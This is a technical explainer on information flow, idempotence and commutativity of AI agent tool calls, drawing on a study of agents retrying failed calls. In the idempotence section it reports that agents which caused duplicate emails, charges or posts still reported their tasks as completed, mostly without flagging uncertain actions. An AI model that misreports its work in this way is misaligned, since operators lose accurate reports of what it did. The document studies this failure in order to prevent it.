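Gradual release requires this set to stay the same between deliberate releases. If $k(t)$ is the observer's knowledge after outputs $t$, then

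$$k(t\,v) = k(t) \quad \text{whenever the next output } v \text{ is not a release.}$$

The system would violate this if the order of the inbox later revealed that the message was number 7.

With definitions like this, a guarantee for a stronger observer may not carry over to a weaker one. In *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies*, van Delft, Hunt and Sands (2015) explain an example from Askarov and Chong in which a program sends a secret to a user who has permission to see it, and keeps sending it after the permission ends. The program satisfies the definition for a user who remembers the secret, because the later messages reveal nothing new, but it fails for a weaker observer who has forgotten the secret and learns it again from a forbidden message.

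*PerMIT* (2026) applies gradual release to the stored memory of AI agents and finds a similar problem with random choices. Its guarantee covers an observer who knows the outcomes of the system's coin flips, but may fail for one who doesn't. For example, suppose a permitted release shows a secret bit, inverted if a coin landed heads. An observer who knows how the coin landed learns the secret from the release, while one who doesn't know learns it only when a later output reveals the coin. That later output is not a permitted release.

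Neither case contradicts the proof that guarantees carry over to coarser observers. That proof concerns whether an observer can detect a difference, whereas gradual release limits when an observer's knowledge may increase. An observer who learns less overall may still learn something at a point where gradual release forbids it.

### Observers who see only some properties

Ordinary noninterference assumes that the observer sees the exact value of everything public. Giacobazzi and Mastroeni (2004), in *Abstract Non-Interference*, generalized it by making the observer's power a parameter. In its simplest version, a program $f$ is secure if, for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

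$$\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad \rho(f(x_1)) = \rho(f(x_2)).$$

Here $\rho$ gives the property of the output that the observer can see, and $\phi$ determines which inputs to compare. Ordinary noninterference is the case where $\phi$ gives the exact public inputs and $\rho$ gives the exact public outputs.

Consider a program with a public whole number $l$ and a secret whole number $h$:

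```
l := l + 2*h
```

Let $\phi$ give the starting value of $l$, so that we compare runs that differ only in $h$. If $l$ starts at 5, it ends at 5 when $h = 0$ and at 11 when $h = 3$, so an observer who sees exact values can distinguish these secrets. The program is secure against an observer who sees only whether the result is odd or even, because adding $2h$ never changes the parity. It is not secure against an observer who sees only the sign, because $l$ ends at −3 when $h = -4$.

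One can also start from the program and look for the strongest observer against whom it is secure. *Abstract Non-Interference* (Mastroeni, 2005), a doctoral thesis, develops this approach. In the example, the strongest such observer is the parity observer. As $h$ varies, $l + 2h$ takes every value with the same parity as $l$, so an observer who learns nothing about $h$ cannot distinguish those values.

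Each tool call also has a strongest observer for whom it is side-effect-free. We can find this observer by treating each state as equivalent to the state after the call, then adding only the equivalences needed for later actions to take equivalent states to equivalent states. If nothing else on the server depends on the log, the strongest such observer for `peek_message(7)` sees everything except the log lines that such calls add.

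Making an observer's view less precise doesn't always hide a call. Suppose a page shows the length of the log in whole thousands of lines. Most calls to `peek_message(7)` leave the page unchanged, but a call that adds the 1,000th line changes it. Therefore, `peek_message(7)` is not side-effect-free for someone who sees only this page.

An observer can also learn one property of the input by seeing a different property of the output. Mastroeni and Pasqua give a program that returns the square of an even number and minus the square of an odd one. Someone who sees only the sign of the result learns whether the input was even. Seeing the exact result, however, does not reveal the input's sign, since 3 and −3 both give −9. The full definition therefore has a third parameter for the property of the input to protect.

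### Measuring leaks in bits

The ordering of observers does not tell us how much an observer learns. Quantitative information flow measures this, usually in bits. Suppose the agent has read one of eight messages, all equally likely, and the observer wants to know which. The Shannon entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

measures the observer's uncertainty, where $p_i$ is the probability of message $i$. Here it is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

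*Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) defines the leak as the uncertainty before the observation minus the uncertainty after it. If the message number alone determines what the observer sees, the observation sorts the eight messages into groups that look the same. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) uses this link between groups and entropy, in which the leak equals the entropy of the groups. Learning whether the message was number 7 leaks

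$$\tfrac18 \log_2 8 + \tfrac78 \log_2 \tfrac87 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits.}$$

| What the observer learns | Sizes of the groups | Average leak | Chance of then guessing the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 bits | 1/8 |
| Whether it was number 7 | 1 and 7 | 0.54 bits | 1/4 |
| Whether the number was even | 4 and 4 | 1 bit | 1/4 |
| The number | eight groups of 1 | 3 bits | 1 |

*Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) notes that a leak of zero corresponds to noninterference. The leak to a finer observer is always at least as large as the leak to a coarser one.

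A page that leaks less information on average can still let an observer identify a message more often. Suppose there are 1,024 messages, and one page shows the message's number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise shows nothing. This page leaks about 1.4 bits out of 10 on average. A second page always shows which quarter of the mailbox the message is in, which leaks 2 bits. An observer of the first page can identify the message about 12.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the second.

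*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) credits this objection to Geoffrey Smith, who proposed measuring how much an observation improves the chance of guessing the secret. His measure, min-entropy leakage, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that chance rises. For the eight messages, "was it number 7?" leaks 1 bit because it doubles the chance from 1/8 to 1/4. A later generalization, $g$-leakage, lets the analyst assign a payoff to each guess, so a nearly correct guess can also count.

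A small leak may be tolerable if the secret stays hard to guess and something limits how often the leak can happen. One attempt at a random four-digit PIN leaks on average about 0.0015 of the PIN's 13.3 bits. If the system locks after three attempts, an attacker has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN, but without the lock the attacker can try every PIN.

Separate leaks add up because each can rule out further possibilities. Three yes-or-no answers that each halve the remaining candidates leak 3 bits and identify one of eight messages. Repeating a question adds nothing if the answer is always the same, but if the answers are noisy, repetition lets the observer infer the true one more reliably.

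For example, the green dot in the previous section made the owner 90% confident of a peek. If the server generates the dot anew each time the owner reloads the page, a second green dot raises that confidence to about 98.8%. One look leaks 0.53 bits on average, and two looks leak 0.74 bits, which is less than twice as much because the second look partly repeats what the first revealed.

*Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) starts from the rule that the total leak is at most the sum of the separate leaks if the observations are independent given the secret. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) proves that under the same condition, privacy degrades exponentially as observations accumulate. The two bits set by one coin show why independence matters. If there is a 50% chance that the call happened, each reader alone learns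 nothing about whether it did, but together they learn 1 bit.

Repeated calls are also a problem for definitions that ignore small differences. *Observer-Quotient Security* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026) measures how far apart two states are by the largest difference in the probability of any event that the observer can see. With a tolerance of 0.01, a call that changes one probability from 0.50 to 0.51 passes, and so does a second call that changes it from 0.51 to 0.52. But together the two calls change it by 0.02, which exceeds the tolerance.

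Some designs for AI agents therefore keep a running total of the information leaked. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that has private data and communicates only by choosing from a menu that another agent has written. A choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, however much private data the agent read before choosing. With 256 options, each choice carries up to 8 bits, so ten choices could carry up to 80 bits.

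*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) records how much each answer from a language model may reveal about private documents, and sets a budget based on the risk of inference that the user accepts. One test used a secret code with a million possible values, which takes about 13.8 nats to specify (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Without a budget, the answers revealed the code in 46 of 48 extraction attempts. With a budget of 16 nats, the code never appeared, but the mathematical bound did not guarantee this because the budget exceeded the 13.8 nats needed to specify the code.

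## Idempotence: when repeating a call changes nothing more

An agent that gets no answer to a call often repeats it. This does no harm if the call has no side effects, but many calls that do have side effects are also safe to repeat. For example, deleting message 7 a second time deletes nothing more.

With $c(s)$ again standing for the state after call $c$, the call is idempotent if

$$c(c(s)) = c(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

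Setting $x$ to 1 is idempotent, while adding 1 to $x$ is not. The arguments count as part of the call, so `read_message(7)` and `read_message(8)` are different calls.

Taken literally, the equation fails for any call to a server that logs its requests, because the second call adds a second line. We can again name an observer. A call is idempotent for observer $P$ if

$$c(c(s)) \sim_P c(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

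where $\sim_P$ still means that no experiment open to $P$ distinguishes the two states. `read_message(7)` is idempotent for the mailbox owner, because the second call finds the flag already cleared. It is not idempotent for the provider, who can see the extra log line. The condition mentions only two calls, but it covers any number. Applied to the state $c(s)$, it makes three calls look the same as two, which already look the same as one.

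Every call that is side-effect-free for $P$ is idempotent for $P$. Side-effect freedom means that $t \sim_P c(t)$ for every state $t$. Choosing $t = c(s)$ gives $c(s) \sim_P c(c(s))$, which is the condition for idempotence.

An idempotent call can still have side effects, as deletion shows. Repeating `delete_message(7)` removes nothing more, so the call is idempotent for the owner. But the owner can see that the first call removed message 7 from the inbox. Side-effect freedom requires the call to be invisible from every starting state, whereas idempotence requires this only from states the call has just produced.

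### State, answer and visible history

"Doing it twice is the same as doing it once" can refer to the final state, to the answer, or to everything an observer sees along the way. The three can come apart:

| Call, made twice | Mailbox afterwards | Answers | New log lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_message(7)` | same as after one call | "done", then "not found" | 2 |
| `send_email(...)` | two emails sent instead of one | "sent", then "sent" | 2 |
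| `peek_message(7)` | same as after one call | the same text twice | 2 |

Comparing answers alone would make sending an email look idempotent and deleting a message look risky, which is the wrong way round.

The difference in answers still matters to an agent that retries. Suppose the first `delete_message(7)` succeeds but its answer gets lost. The agent retries and sees only the second answer, "not found". It cannot tell whether its first call removed the message, someone else did, or the number was wrong. A program that treats "not found" as a failure may report that the deletion failed.

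Repeating a call can change the visible history even if the final state and the answers stay the same. If the owner's screen briefly shows "Updating…" at every call, an owner who is watching sees the message twice. The server records such events in the log, which makes them part of the state, so the provider can count them later.

### Idempotent methods in HTTP

HTTP is the protocol that web browsers and most online services use to exchange requests. Each request names a method, such as GET to fetch something, PUT to replace it, DELETE to remove it, or POST to have the server process some data. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard (RFC 9110), calls a method idempotent if several identical requests have the same "intended effect on the server" as one. PUT, DELETE, and the methods that the standard classes as read-only, including GET, are idempotent, but POST is not.

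The word "intended" limits the property to what the client (the program making the request) asked for, so a server may log each request separately or keep a history of revisions. The server may also answer a repeated request differently. The observer is therefore a client that looks at the requested item through the server's interface, rather than the server's operator.

An extension of HTTP for version control appeared to let each PUT create a new revision. Someone pointed out to the working group at the IETF, the body that maintains the standard, that a client unaware of the extension might retry a PUT after a timeout and cause unexpected side effects. The group deliberately loosened the definition in response. It relied on the argument in an earlier message that what matters is the effect on the interface as the client expects it, not what the server does to produce that effect.

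Two identical PUT requests to an article's "current version" may add two entries to its list of versions, so they are idempotent for someone who reads only the current article but not for someone who reads the list. Similarly, DELETE removes the connection between an address and what the server provides there, but the server may keep the underlying data. A client that requests the address sees that the item is gone, while an administrator with access to the disk may still find it.

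The definition is meant to establish when a client may retry a request automatically. Under the standard, a client should not automatically retry a request that uses a non-idempotent method unless it knows that this particular request is nonetheless idempotent, or can detect that the server never applied the original. Proxies, which forward requests for others, must never automatically retry non-idempotent requests.

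### When the repeat comes late

Idempotence compares two calls in a row with one call. It does not cover a repeat that arrives after somebody else has acted. Suppose the agent sets $x$ to 1 and gets no answer. Another party then sets $x$ to 2, and the agent repeats its call:

| Action | Value of $x$ |
|---|---|
| Agent sets $x$ to 1 (answer lost) | 1 |
| Other party sets $x$ to 2 | 2 |
| Agent repeats "set $x$ to 1" | 1 |

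Without the retry, $x$ would be 2. The retry overwrote the other party's change, although "set $x$ to 1" is idempotent even for an observer who sees everything.

After the agent reads message 7, the mailbox owner might mark it as unread again as a reminder to reply. A late repeat of `read_message(7)` removes that reminder by clearing the unread flag. Deleting a file by name carries a similar risk, because if somebody has since saved a new file under the old name, the repeat deletes the new file.

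Let $d$ be the other party's action. Idempotence means that $c\,c$ looks like $c$, but here the history is $c\,d\,c$. If $c$ and $d$ commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, then $c\,d\,c$ looks like $c\,c\,d$ and so like $c\,d$, which makes the repeat harmless. A call that is side-effect-free for an observer doesn't need to commute with $d$, because we can delete it from any point in a history.

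A related problem arises when an agent restarts a task and repeats several calls, because a sequence of idempotent calls may not be idempotent as a whole. Suppose `archive_read()` moves every message marked as read out of the inbox. This call and `read_message(7)` are each idempotent for the owner. If message 7 is unread and the agent runs `archive_read()` and then `read_message(7)`, the second call marks the message as read but leaves it in the inbox. If the agent runs the pair again, `archive_read()` moves message 7 out of the inbox.

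One protection is to make the call conditional. HTTP servers can label each version of an item, and a client can ask the server to apply a change only if the item still has a given label. A late repeat then fails because the label has changed, but the client still has to find out whether its first request succeeded.

### Duplicates by AI agents

Sending an email, charging a card and publishing a post are not idempotent, and agents do all three. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested what happens when such calls fail without revealing whether they took effect. The aim is exactly-once execution, in which every required effect happens and none happens twice. An agent that retries until it gets an answer gets the work done but may do it twice, while one that never retries may leave work undone.

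Li built a sandbox of six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carried out twelve kinds of task, such as announcing a release on two platforms, opening a ticket and emailing a summary. Their instructions were to perform every action exactly once. A hidden ledger recorded every effect, and any extra one counted as a duplicate even if the agent later undid it, because refunding a customer's second charge doesn't change the fact that the customer was charged twice.

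The sandbox could introduce twelve faults:

- **Timeouts:** the service never executes the request; it executes the request but the answer gets lost; it executes the request 90 seconds later; or it does so after a random delay of between 40 seconds and two hours.
- **Server errors:** the service reports an internal error, either without executing the request or after executing it.
- **Partial and double execution:** a batch stops halfway and times out, or the network delivers one request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success.
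- **Clear refusals:** the service is briefly unavailable, is down for good, limits the rate of requests, or has renamed a field.

The study covered 25,930 runs, which Li calls episodes, with nine models from five providers. Most runs used a minimal program around the model, and the rest used an existing agent program (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent or OpenAI's Codex CLI). The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate for the six strongest models.

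| What the agent saw | What had happened | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | executed, answer lost | 0.5% |
| Server error | executed anyway | 8% |
| Timeout | still in flight, executed 90 seconds later | 56% |
| Success | delivered and executed twice | 74% |

When the service's response was lost, the strongest models almost always checked whether the effect existed and repeated the call only if it did not. Two weaker models duplicated the effect in 18% of these episodes, and in 47% of those with a misleading server error. The strong models were still willing to retry. When the service had never executed the request, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and duplicated the effect in 0.6%.

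Reading back fails if the request is still in transit, because there is nothing to find yet. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on the simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts and then published again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt, and the agent reported the task as completed. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault but asked a human operator instead, and only one post appeared.

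Double delivery gives the agent no reason to check anything, so nearly every model had the same rate, 74% or 75%. That figure mainly reflects how many of the sandbox's calls lacked protection against duplicates. All the rates in the table cover only cases where the fault occurred, and the study does not measure how often such faults happen in real services. The services were simulated, and the estimates are uncertain because there were only twelve kinds of task. For most of the strong models, the 95% interval for double delivery runs from 57% to 86%.

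Agents were less careful without the sentence that asked for each action to happen exactly once. In a comparison with six models, removing it raised duplicates from 12% to 22% when agents could read back whether the action had already happened, and from 58% to 71% when the request was still in flight.

Agents seldom noticed their duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes had at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes. In 80%, it also listed no action with an uncertain outcome, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for duplicates.

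### Why checking first is not enough

Li proves that an agent cannot guarantee exactly-once execution by checking alone unless it knows a limit on how long a request can take, so a better model could not have solved the problem of requests in flight.

Suppose a non-idempotent request times out at time $t_0$, and the service either never executes it or executes it late, at $t_0 + \delta$. A policy chooses the agent's next action using only what the agent has seen so far. Reads of the service's state may also lag, so a read at time $t$ shows only effects from before $t - \lambda$.

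Li's first proposition says that if a policy is certain to complete the task within time $T$ in the world where the request never executes, then it is certain to cause a duplicate in the late world whenever $\delta > T + \lambda$. The proof has three steps:

1. If the service never executes the original, only a second request can complete the task. The policy therefore sends one by time $t_0 + T$.
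2. In the late world, the effect of the original stays invisible until $t_0 + \delta + \lambda$, which is later than $t_0 + T$. Until then, the agent sees the same things in both worlds.
3. The policy depends only on what the agent has seen, so it sends the second request in the late world too. The original then executes as well, which makes two.

The agent can't observe enough of the system's state to decide whether to repeat the call. The request in flight is part of that state because it affects what happens later, but none of the agent's tools can show it. In the earlier sections, a call was harmless because an observer couldn't distinguish two states. Here that inability is harmful, because the agent should repeat the call in one state and do nothing in the other.

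Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, states the general condition. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories that look the same to the agent, and let $A(h)$ and $A(h')$ be the sets of actions that are safe after each. If

$$A(h) \cap A(h') = \varnothing,$$

then no single action is safe after both. A stronger model may guess better which history is the true one, but it can't guarantee the right action. Either the tool has to give the agent more information, so that the histories look different, or it has to make some action safe in both cases.

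Li's measurements agree with the theory. In pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the timed-out request had taken effect, agents made the same first move 87% of the time. Two runs of an identical episode started with the same move 82% of the time, so the agents had no sign of the difference.

Asking the operator helps because the operator is a stronger observer, who can inspect what the service did. In faulty episodes where the service offered no way to read back, the strongest models asked the operator 87% of the time and duplicated only 13% of the time. Where they could read back, they relied on what they found, even though it couldn't show delayed effects, and they duplicated more often, in 28% to 31% of episodes.

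Promising to check on the agent's behalf can also increase duplicates. One software layer in the study announced that it would verify the outcome before any identical retry, but its check could not detect requests in flight either. With this layer, GPT-6 Sol turned to the operator in 3% of episodes with a request in flight, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

If the agent knows that every request finishes within a time $\Delta$, it can wait until $t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$ and then read back. Li tested this with software that did the waiting. When the true delay was always 90 seconds, waiting 60 seconds gave exactly-once execution in 43% of episodes, and waiting 120 seconds raised this to 99%. When delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour achieved it in only 84% of episodes, which took 50 minutes on average. When agents themselves chose to wait at least a minute before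 repeating a request still in flight, they caused a duplicate in all 123 episodes. Almost all of them waited for the lag stated in the tool's description, but counted it from the error instead of from the unknown moment when the request would execute.

### Idempotency keys

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the caller attaches to a request and to every retry of it. The service executes the request the first time it receives the key and stores the response with the key. If the same key arrives again, the service only returns the stored response.

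Let $c_k$ be the call with key $k$, and leave the log out of the state. After the first call, the service has stored $k$, so a second call changes nothing and $c_k(c_k(s)) = c_k(s)$. Keys also solve the problem of late repeats. If $w$ stands for anything that any party does in between, then

$$c_k(w(c_k(s))) = w(c_k(s)),$$

as long as nothing in $w$ makes the service forget the key. If "set $x$ to 1" carries a key, a repeat that arrives after another party has set $x$ to 2 leaves it at 2. Because the service stores the answer as well, an agent whose first answer got lost receives "done" and not "not found". The provider still sees both requests in the log.

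Li's second proposition is that keys are enough for exactly-once execution. Suppose a service executes the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If an agent repeats a request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, the request is executed exactly once, whether the service never executed the original, executed it, executed part of it, executed it late, or received it twice. The agent doesn't need to know which of these happened. All copies carry the same key, so the request takes effect at most once, and the acknowledgement shows that it took effect at least once.

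In the original sandbox, only charges and posts on one social platform accepted idempotency keys. When Li changed the services so that every non-idempotent call accepted one, four of the models, with no other help, attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault. Their rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for requests in flight and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. Li added this experiment after preregistering the study and therefore classes it as exploratory.

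The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Across the experiments with late execution, agents reused the original key in 432 retries and caused no duplicates. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries caused a duplicate. In two others, the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft that may become a standard, sets out most of the requirements for a service that uses keys. The service should reject a repeated key if the request's contents have changed, and report a conflict if a repeat arrives while the original is still running. If keys expire, it must publish how long it keeps them. It also has to guard against callers who guess other people's keys to obtain their stored answers. To ensure that each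 key's request executes at most once, it must record the key and carry out the effect as a single step. Otherwise, if it charges a card and crashes before recording the key, a retry will charge the card again.

The guarantee can expire. *Advanced error handling*, from the payment company Stripe, explains that version 1 of Stripe's interface keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which a repeat can execute as a new request. Callers who still don't know the outcome after 24 hours should look up what happened instead of retrying with the old key or a new one.

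The stored answer can also mislead. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says that the service saves the first result for each key, even if it is an internal error. Such an error doesn't show whether the payment went through, and every retry with the same key returns the same error for as long as Stripe keeps it. An agent following Li's rule would keep repeating the call without receiving an acknowledgement. There would be no duplicate payment, but the agent would have to find out the outcome another way.

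Callers also need a way to choose keys. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. The agent doesn't have to remember earlier keys, but the interval has to be chosen carefully. A retry just after an interval ends gets a new key and may cause a duplicate. If the agent means to send two identical emails within one interval, they share a key and the second is never sent.

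Leaving the choice of key to the model is risky. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was described as an "Alternative key string". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time. Li recommends that the software around the model fix one key for each intended action and replace any other key that the model supplies on a retry.

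## Commutativity: when the order of calls does not matter

A late retry does no harm if it commutes with whatever happened in the meantime. Order also matters when an agent makes several calls at once, or when several agents work on the same system, because nobody controls which call arrives first.

Two calls $c$ and $d$ commute if their order makes no difference. Starting from a state $s$, we can look for a difference in three places:

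- **The final state:** $c(d(s)) = d(c(s))$, so both orders leave exactly the same data.
- **The answers:** each call returns the same answer in either order.
- **Later calls:** $c(d(s)) \sim_P d(c(s))$, so no experiment open to observer $P$ can show afterwards which call came first.

Comparing final states is usually too strict a test of whether two calls commute. For example, `read_message(7)` and `read_message(8)` leave the same messages unread in either order, but their log lines appear in a different order, and only the provider can see that difference. Comparing answers alone is too lenient, because "set $x$ to 1" and "set $x$ to 2" may both return "done" in either order, even though the final value of $x$ depends on which call runs last.

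We therefore say that two calls commute in their effects for $P$ if the condition on later calls holds. They commute fully for $P$ if the answers $P$ sees also match. Calls may commute in either sense in some states but not in others.

### What callers can observe

Clements, Kaashoek and colleagues (2015), in *The Scalable Commutativity Rule*, combine answers and later calls in a definition that never mentions stored data. They study operating systems, where programs on many processor cores call the same functions. Their specification $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all histories that the system may produce, including the answers. Let $X$ be a history so far, $Y$ the calls in question with their answers, and $Y'$ any reordering of $Y$ that keeps each thread's own calls in order. The calls in $Y$ commute after $X$ if, for every continuation $Z$,

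$$X\,Y\,Z \in \mathcal{S} \quad \text{if and only if} \quad X\,Y'\,Z \in \mathcal{S}.$$

$Y$ includes the answers, so the same answers must be possible in the new order. No later call may reveal the order either, because $Z$ can be anything.

Two calls can commute even when their order affects the contents of memory. If a program stores a set as a list, as in Sannella and Tarlecki's example, adding 3 and then 5 produces a different list from adding 5 and then 3, but the two calls commute for callers who can only check membership.

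Changing what a call returns can change whether it commutes. If two threads each increment a counter that starts at 2, and the call returns the new value, one thread gets 3 and the other gets 4, which reveals the order. If the call returns nothing, the increments commute. The Unix standard requires the call that opens a file to return the lowest unused number as a handle, so two threads opening files can tell which went first, although few programs depend on this. Clements and colleagues point out that allowing any unused number would let the calls commute.

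According to their scalable commutativity rule, calls that commute in some situation can be implemented so that, during those calls, no core writes memory that another core reads or writes. Calls implemented this way rarely slow each other down. For the counter that returns nothing, each thread can keep its own count, and the system adds the counts when somebody asks for the total. Clements and colleagues generated 26,238 tests of commuting calls from a model of 18 operating-system functions. Linux avoided memory conflicts in 65% of the tests, and an operating system they designed with the rule did so in 99%.

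The rule needs a slightly stricter definition than the one above. Suppose one thread sets a value to 1 and then to 2, while another thread sets it to 2. Every possible order ends with 2, so no later call can reveal which order occurred. But after each thread has made only one call, the value may be 1 or 2, depending on which call came first. The system has to keep track of that order because the third call might never come. Clements and colleagues therefore require every initial part of every reordering to commute as well.

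### Withdrawals and deposits

Whether two calls commute can depend on the state in which they run. Suppose two people withdraw 80 and 50 from the same account. If the balance is 200, both withdrawals succeed in either order and leave 70. If the balance is 100, the bank refuses whichever withdrawal comes second, so the final balance is 20 if the 80 is withdrawn first and 50 if the 50 is withdrawn first.

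Weihl (1988), in *Commutativity-Based Concurrency Control for Abstract Data Types*, treats the result as part of the operation, so a successful withdrawal and a refused one are different operations. He then distinguishes two ways for operations to commute:

- They commute forward if, whenever each could run on its own from the current state, they can run in either order and lead to the same state.
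- They commute backward if, whenever they can run in one order, they can also run in the other and lead to the same state.

Both definitions cover all starting states, and neither implies the other:

| Operations | Commute forward? | Commute backward? |
|---|---|---|
| Two successful withdrawals | No. At 100, the account can cover 80 or 50 but not both. | Yes. If 80 and 50 both succeeded, the balance was at least 130, which is enough in either order. |
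| A deposit and a successful withdrawal | Yes. If the balance already covers the withdrawal, a deposit does no harm. | No. At 20, a deposit of 50 makes a withdrawal of 60 possible, but the withdrawal could not have come first. |

The definition a database needs depends on how it cancels unfinished work. Some databases let each transaction (a group of operations that must take effect together or not at all) work on a private copy until it finishes. If an account holds 100, two transactions could each read that balance and approve withdrawals of 80 and 50, leaving the account at −30. Such a database needs forward commutativity to prevent these withdrawals from overlapping.

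Other databases change the shared balance immediately and undo the changes if a transaction fails, so they need backward commutativity. Overlapping withdrawals are safe, because the later one is checked against the reduced balance. But suppose the balance is 20, one transaction deposits 50, and another then withdraws 60. If the deposit fails, undoing it leaves −40.

In *The Impact of Recovery on Concurrency Control*, Weihl (1989) proves that these requirements are exact for the two methods. He also shows that databases of the second type need to block operations in only one direction. A withdrawal must wait for an unfinished deposit, but a deposit need not wait for an unfinished withdrawal, because adding money never makes the withdrawal impossible.

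### Moving one action past another

One-way commutation also helps show when a series of steps is safe from interruption. If two threads both run `x := x+1`, and each reads $x$ before the other writes it, $x$ rises by only 1. Programmers prevent this with a lock that only one thread can hold at a time.

In *Pretending Atomicity*, Lamport and Schneider (1989) use a theory by Lipton to explain why locks work. An action is a right mover if it can swap with any action of another thread that comes immediately after it without changing the resulting state. A left mover can likewise swap with any action of another thread that comes immediately before it.

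Suppose a lock stores a number. A thread acquires the lock by waiting until the number is positive and subtracting 1, and releases it by adding 1. Acquiring is a right mover and releasing is a left mover, but not the other way round. If the number is 0, one thread can release the lock and another can then acquire it, but the acquisition can't come first. Deposits and withdrawals are asymmetric for the same reason.

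Lipton's theorem concerns a sequence made up of right movers, then one action of any kind, then left movers. We can move the right movers later and the left movers earlier until the whole sequence runs without interruption. So to check a program's final results, or whether its threads can block each other forever, we can treat the sequence as one step. (For the second question, a thread that starts the sequence must always be able to finish it.)

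### Reads that change nothing

A call that is side-effect-free for $P$ commutes in its effects with many other calls. Let $c$ be the call, so that $t \sim_P c(t)$ for every state $t$. Suppose another call $d$ preserves the observer's relation, as in Rushby's step consistency: $s \sim_P t$ implies $d(s) \sim_P d(t)$. Then:

1. Applying side-effect freedom to the state $d(s)$ gives $c(d(s)) \sim_P d(s)$.
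2. Side-effect freedom also gives $s \sim_P c(s)$. Since $d$ preserves the relation, $d(s) \sim_P d(c(s))$.
3. Combining these gives $c(d(s)) \sim_P d(c(s))$.

Only step 2 uses the assumption about $d$. To see why we need it, suppose the owner's relation compares the set of unread messages and what the inbox page displays. `peek_message(7)` changes neither. But the provider's `report` doesn't preserve the relation, because it copies the log's length onto that page. The page shows 42 if the peek comes first and 41 if the report does.

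The assumption holds automatically if $\sim_P$ accounts for everything anyone might do later, as Rushby's relation does. But `peek_message(7)` would no longer be side-effect-free under that relation when `report` is available.

The proof covers the calls' effects but not the answers they return. Suppose a support ticket is open, and one agent reads its status while another closes it. Both orders leave the ticket closed, and the read changes nothing. But the reader gets "open" if it reads first and "closed" if it reads second. A read can therefore fail to commute fully with a write, even if the read has no side effects for any observer.

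Some reads commute with writes. In Weihl's example of a set, checking whether 5 is a member commutes with adding 5 if 5 is already in the set, since the answer is "yes" in either order.

Another option is to weaken the guarantee on what a read returns. Gangamreddypalli, Enea and Qadeer (2026), in *Reduction for Structured Concurrent Programs*, attach a timestamp to every value. For their proof, they replace the ordinary read with one that may return the current value or any value with an older timestamp. Any value this read could return just before a write, it could also return just after, so it is a right mover with respect to writes. The value may be out of date, but the program they verify reads all the data twice and accepts the result only if the two readings agree.

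### Three properties that differ

The table compares common tool calls for an observer who can see the data but not the server's log. "Its own kind" means another call to the same tool on the same data, possibly with a different value. Write calls return only "done".

| Tool call | Side-effect-free | Idempotent | Commutes with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | yes | yes | yes |
| Add a member to a set | no | yes | yes |
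| Overwrite a field | no | yes | no |
| Increment a counter | no | no | yes |
| Append to a document | no | no | no |

A call with side effects can be idempotent without commuting with other calls of the same kind, or commute with them without being idempotent. Increments commute, but an agent that retries one may count something twice. Overwriting a field is idempotent, but if two agents overwrite the same field in parallel, which value remains is left to chance. An idempotency key stops a retry from appending the same paragraph twice, but it doesn't determine the order of paragraphs appended by different agents.

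*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) makes the same point by contrasting increments with deletions, which are idempotent but do not commute. For example, deleting a file by name and then creating a new one with that name leaves one file, while the reverse order leaves none.

Side-effect freedom implies the other two properties in the table, but a call that only reads may still fail to commute with a write. Whether calls commute also depends on the answers they return. If the tool for adding to a set returns "added" or "already present", two agents that add the same member get different answers depending on who goes first.

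### Why commutativity is not a property of one tool

Commutativity is a property of a pair of calls, whereas a tool can be read-only or idempotent on its own. Setting the status of ticket 12 commutes with setting the status of ticket 13, but not with setting ticket 12 to another status, so no single label on the tool would be right for every pair of calls. Even a label that is correct for the current tools can become wrong when a new one is added. As Gangamreddypalli and colleagues note, whether an action is a mover depends on which other actions the program contains.

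Some agent software still labels single tools. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that runs tools in parallel by default. Eleven tools carry a flag that makes them run one at a time, and the other 34 need no flag because they are "read-only or idempotent". This may work for those tools, but the same reasoning would also allow two agents to overwrite the same field at once. The designers expect a missing flag to show up in testing as a duplicate write or a lost update, but a lost update may be hard to notice if the remaining value is plausible.

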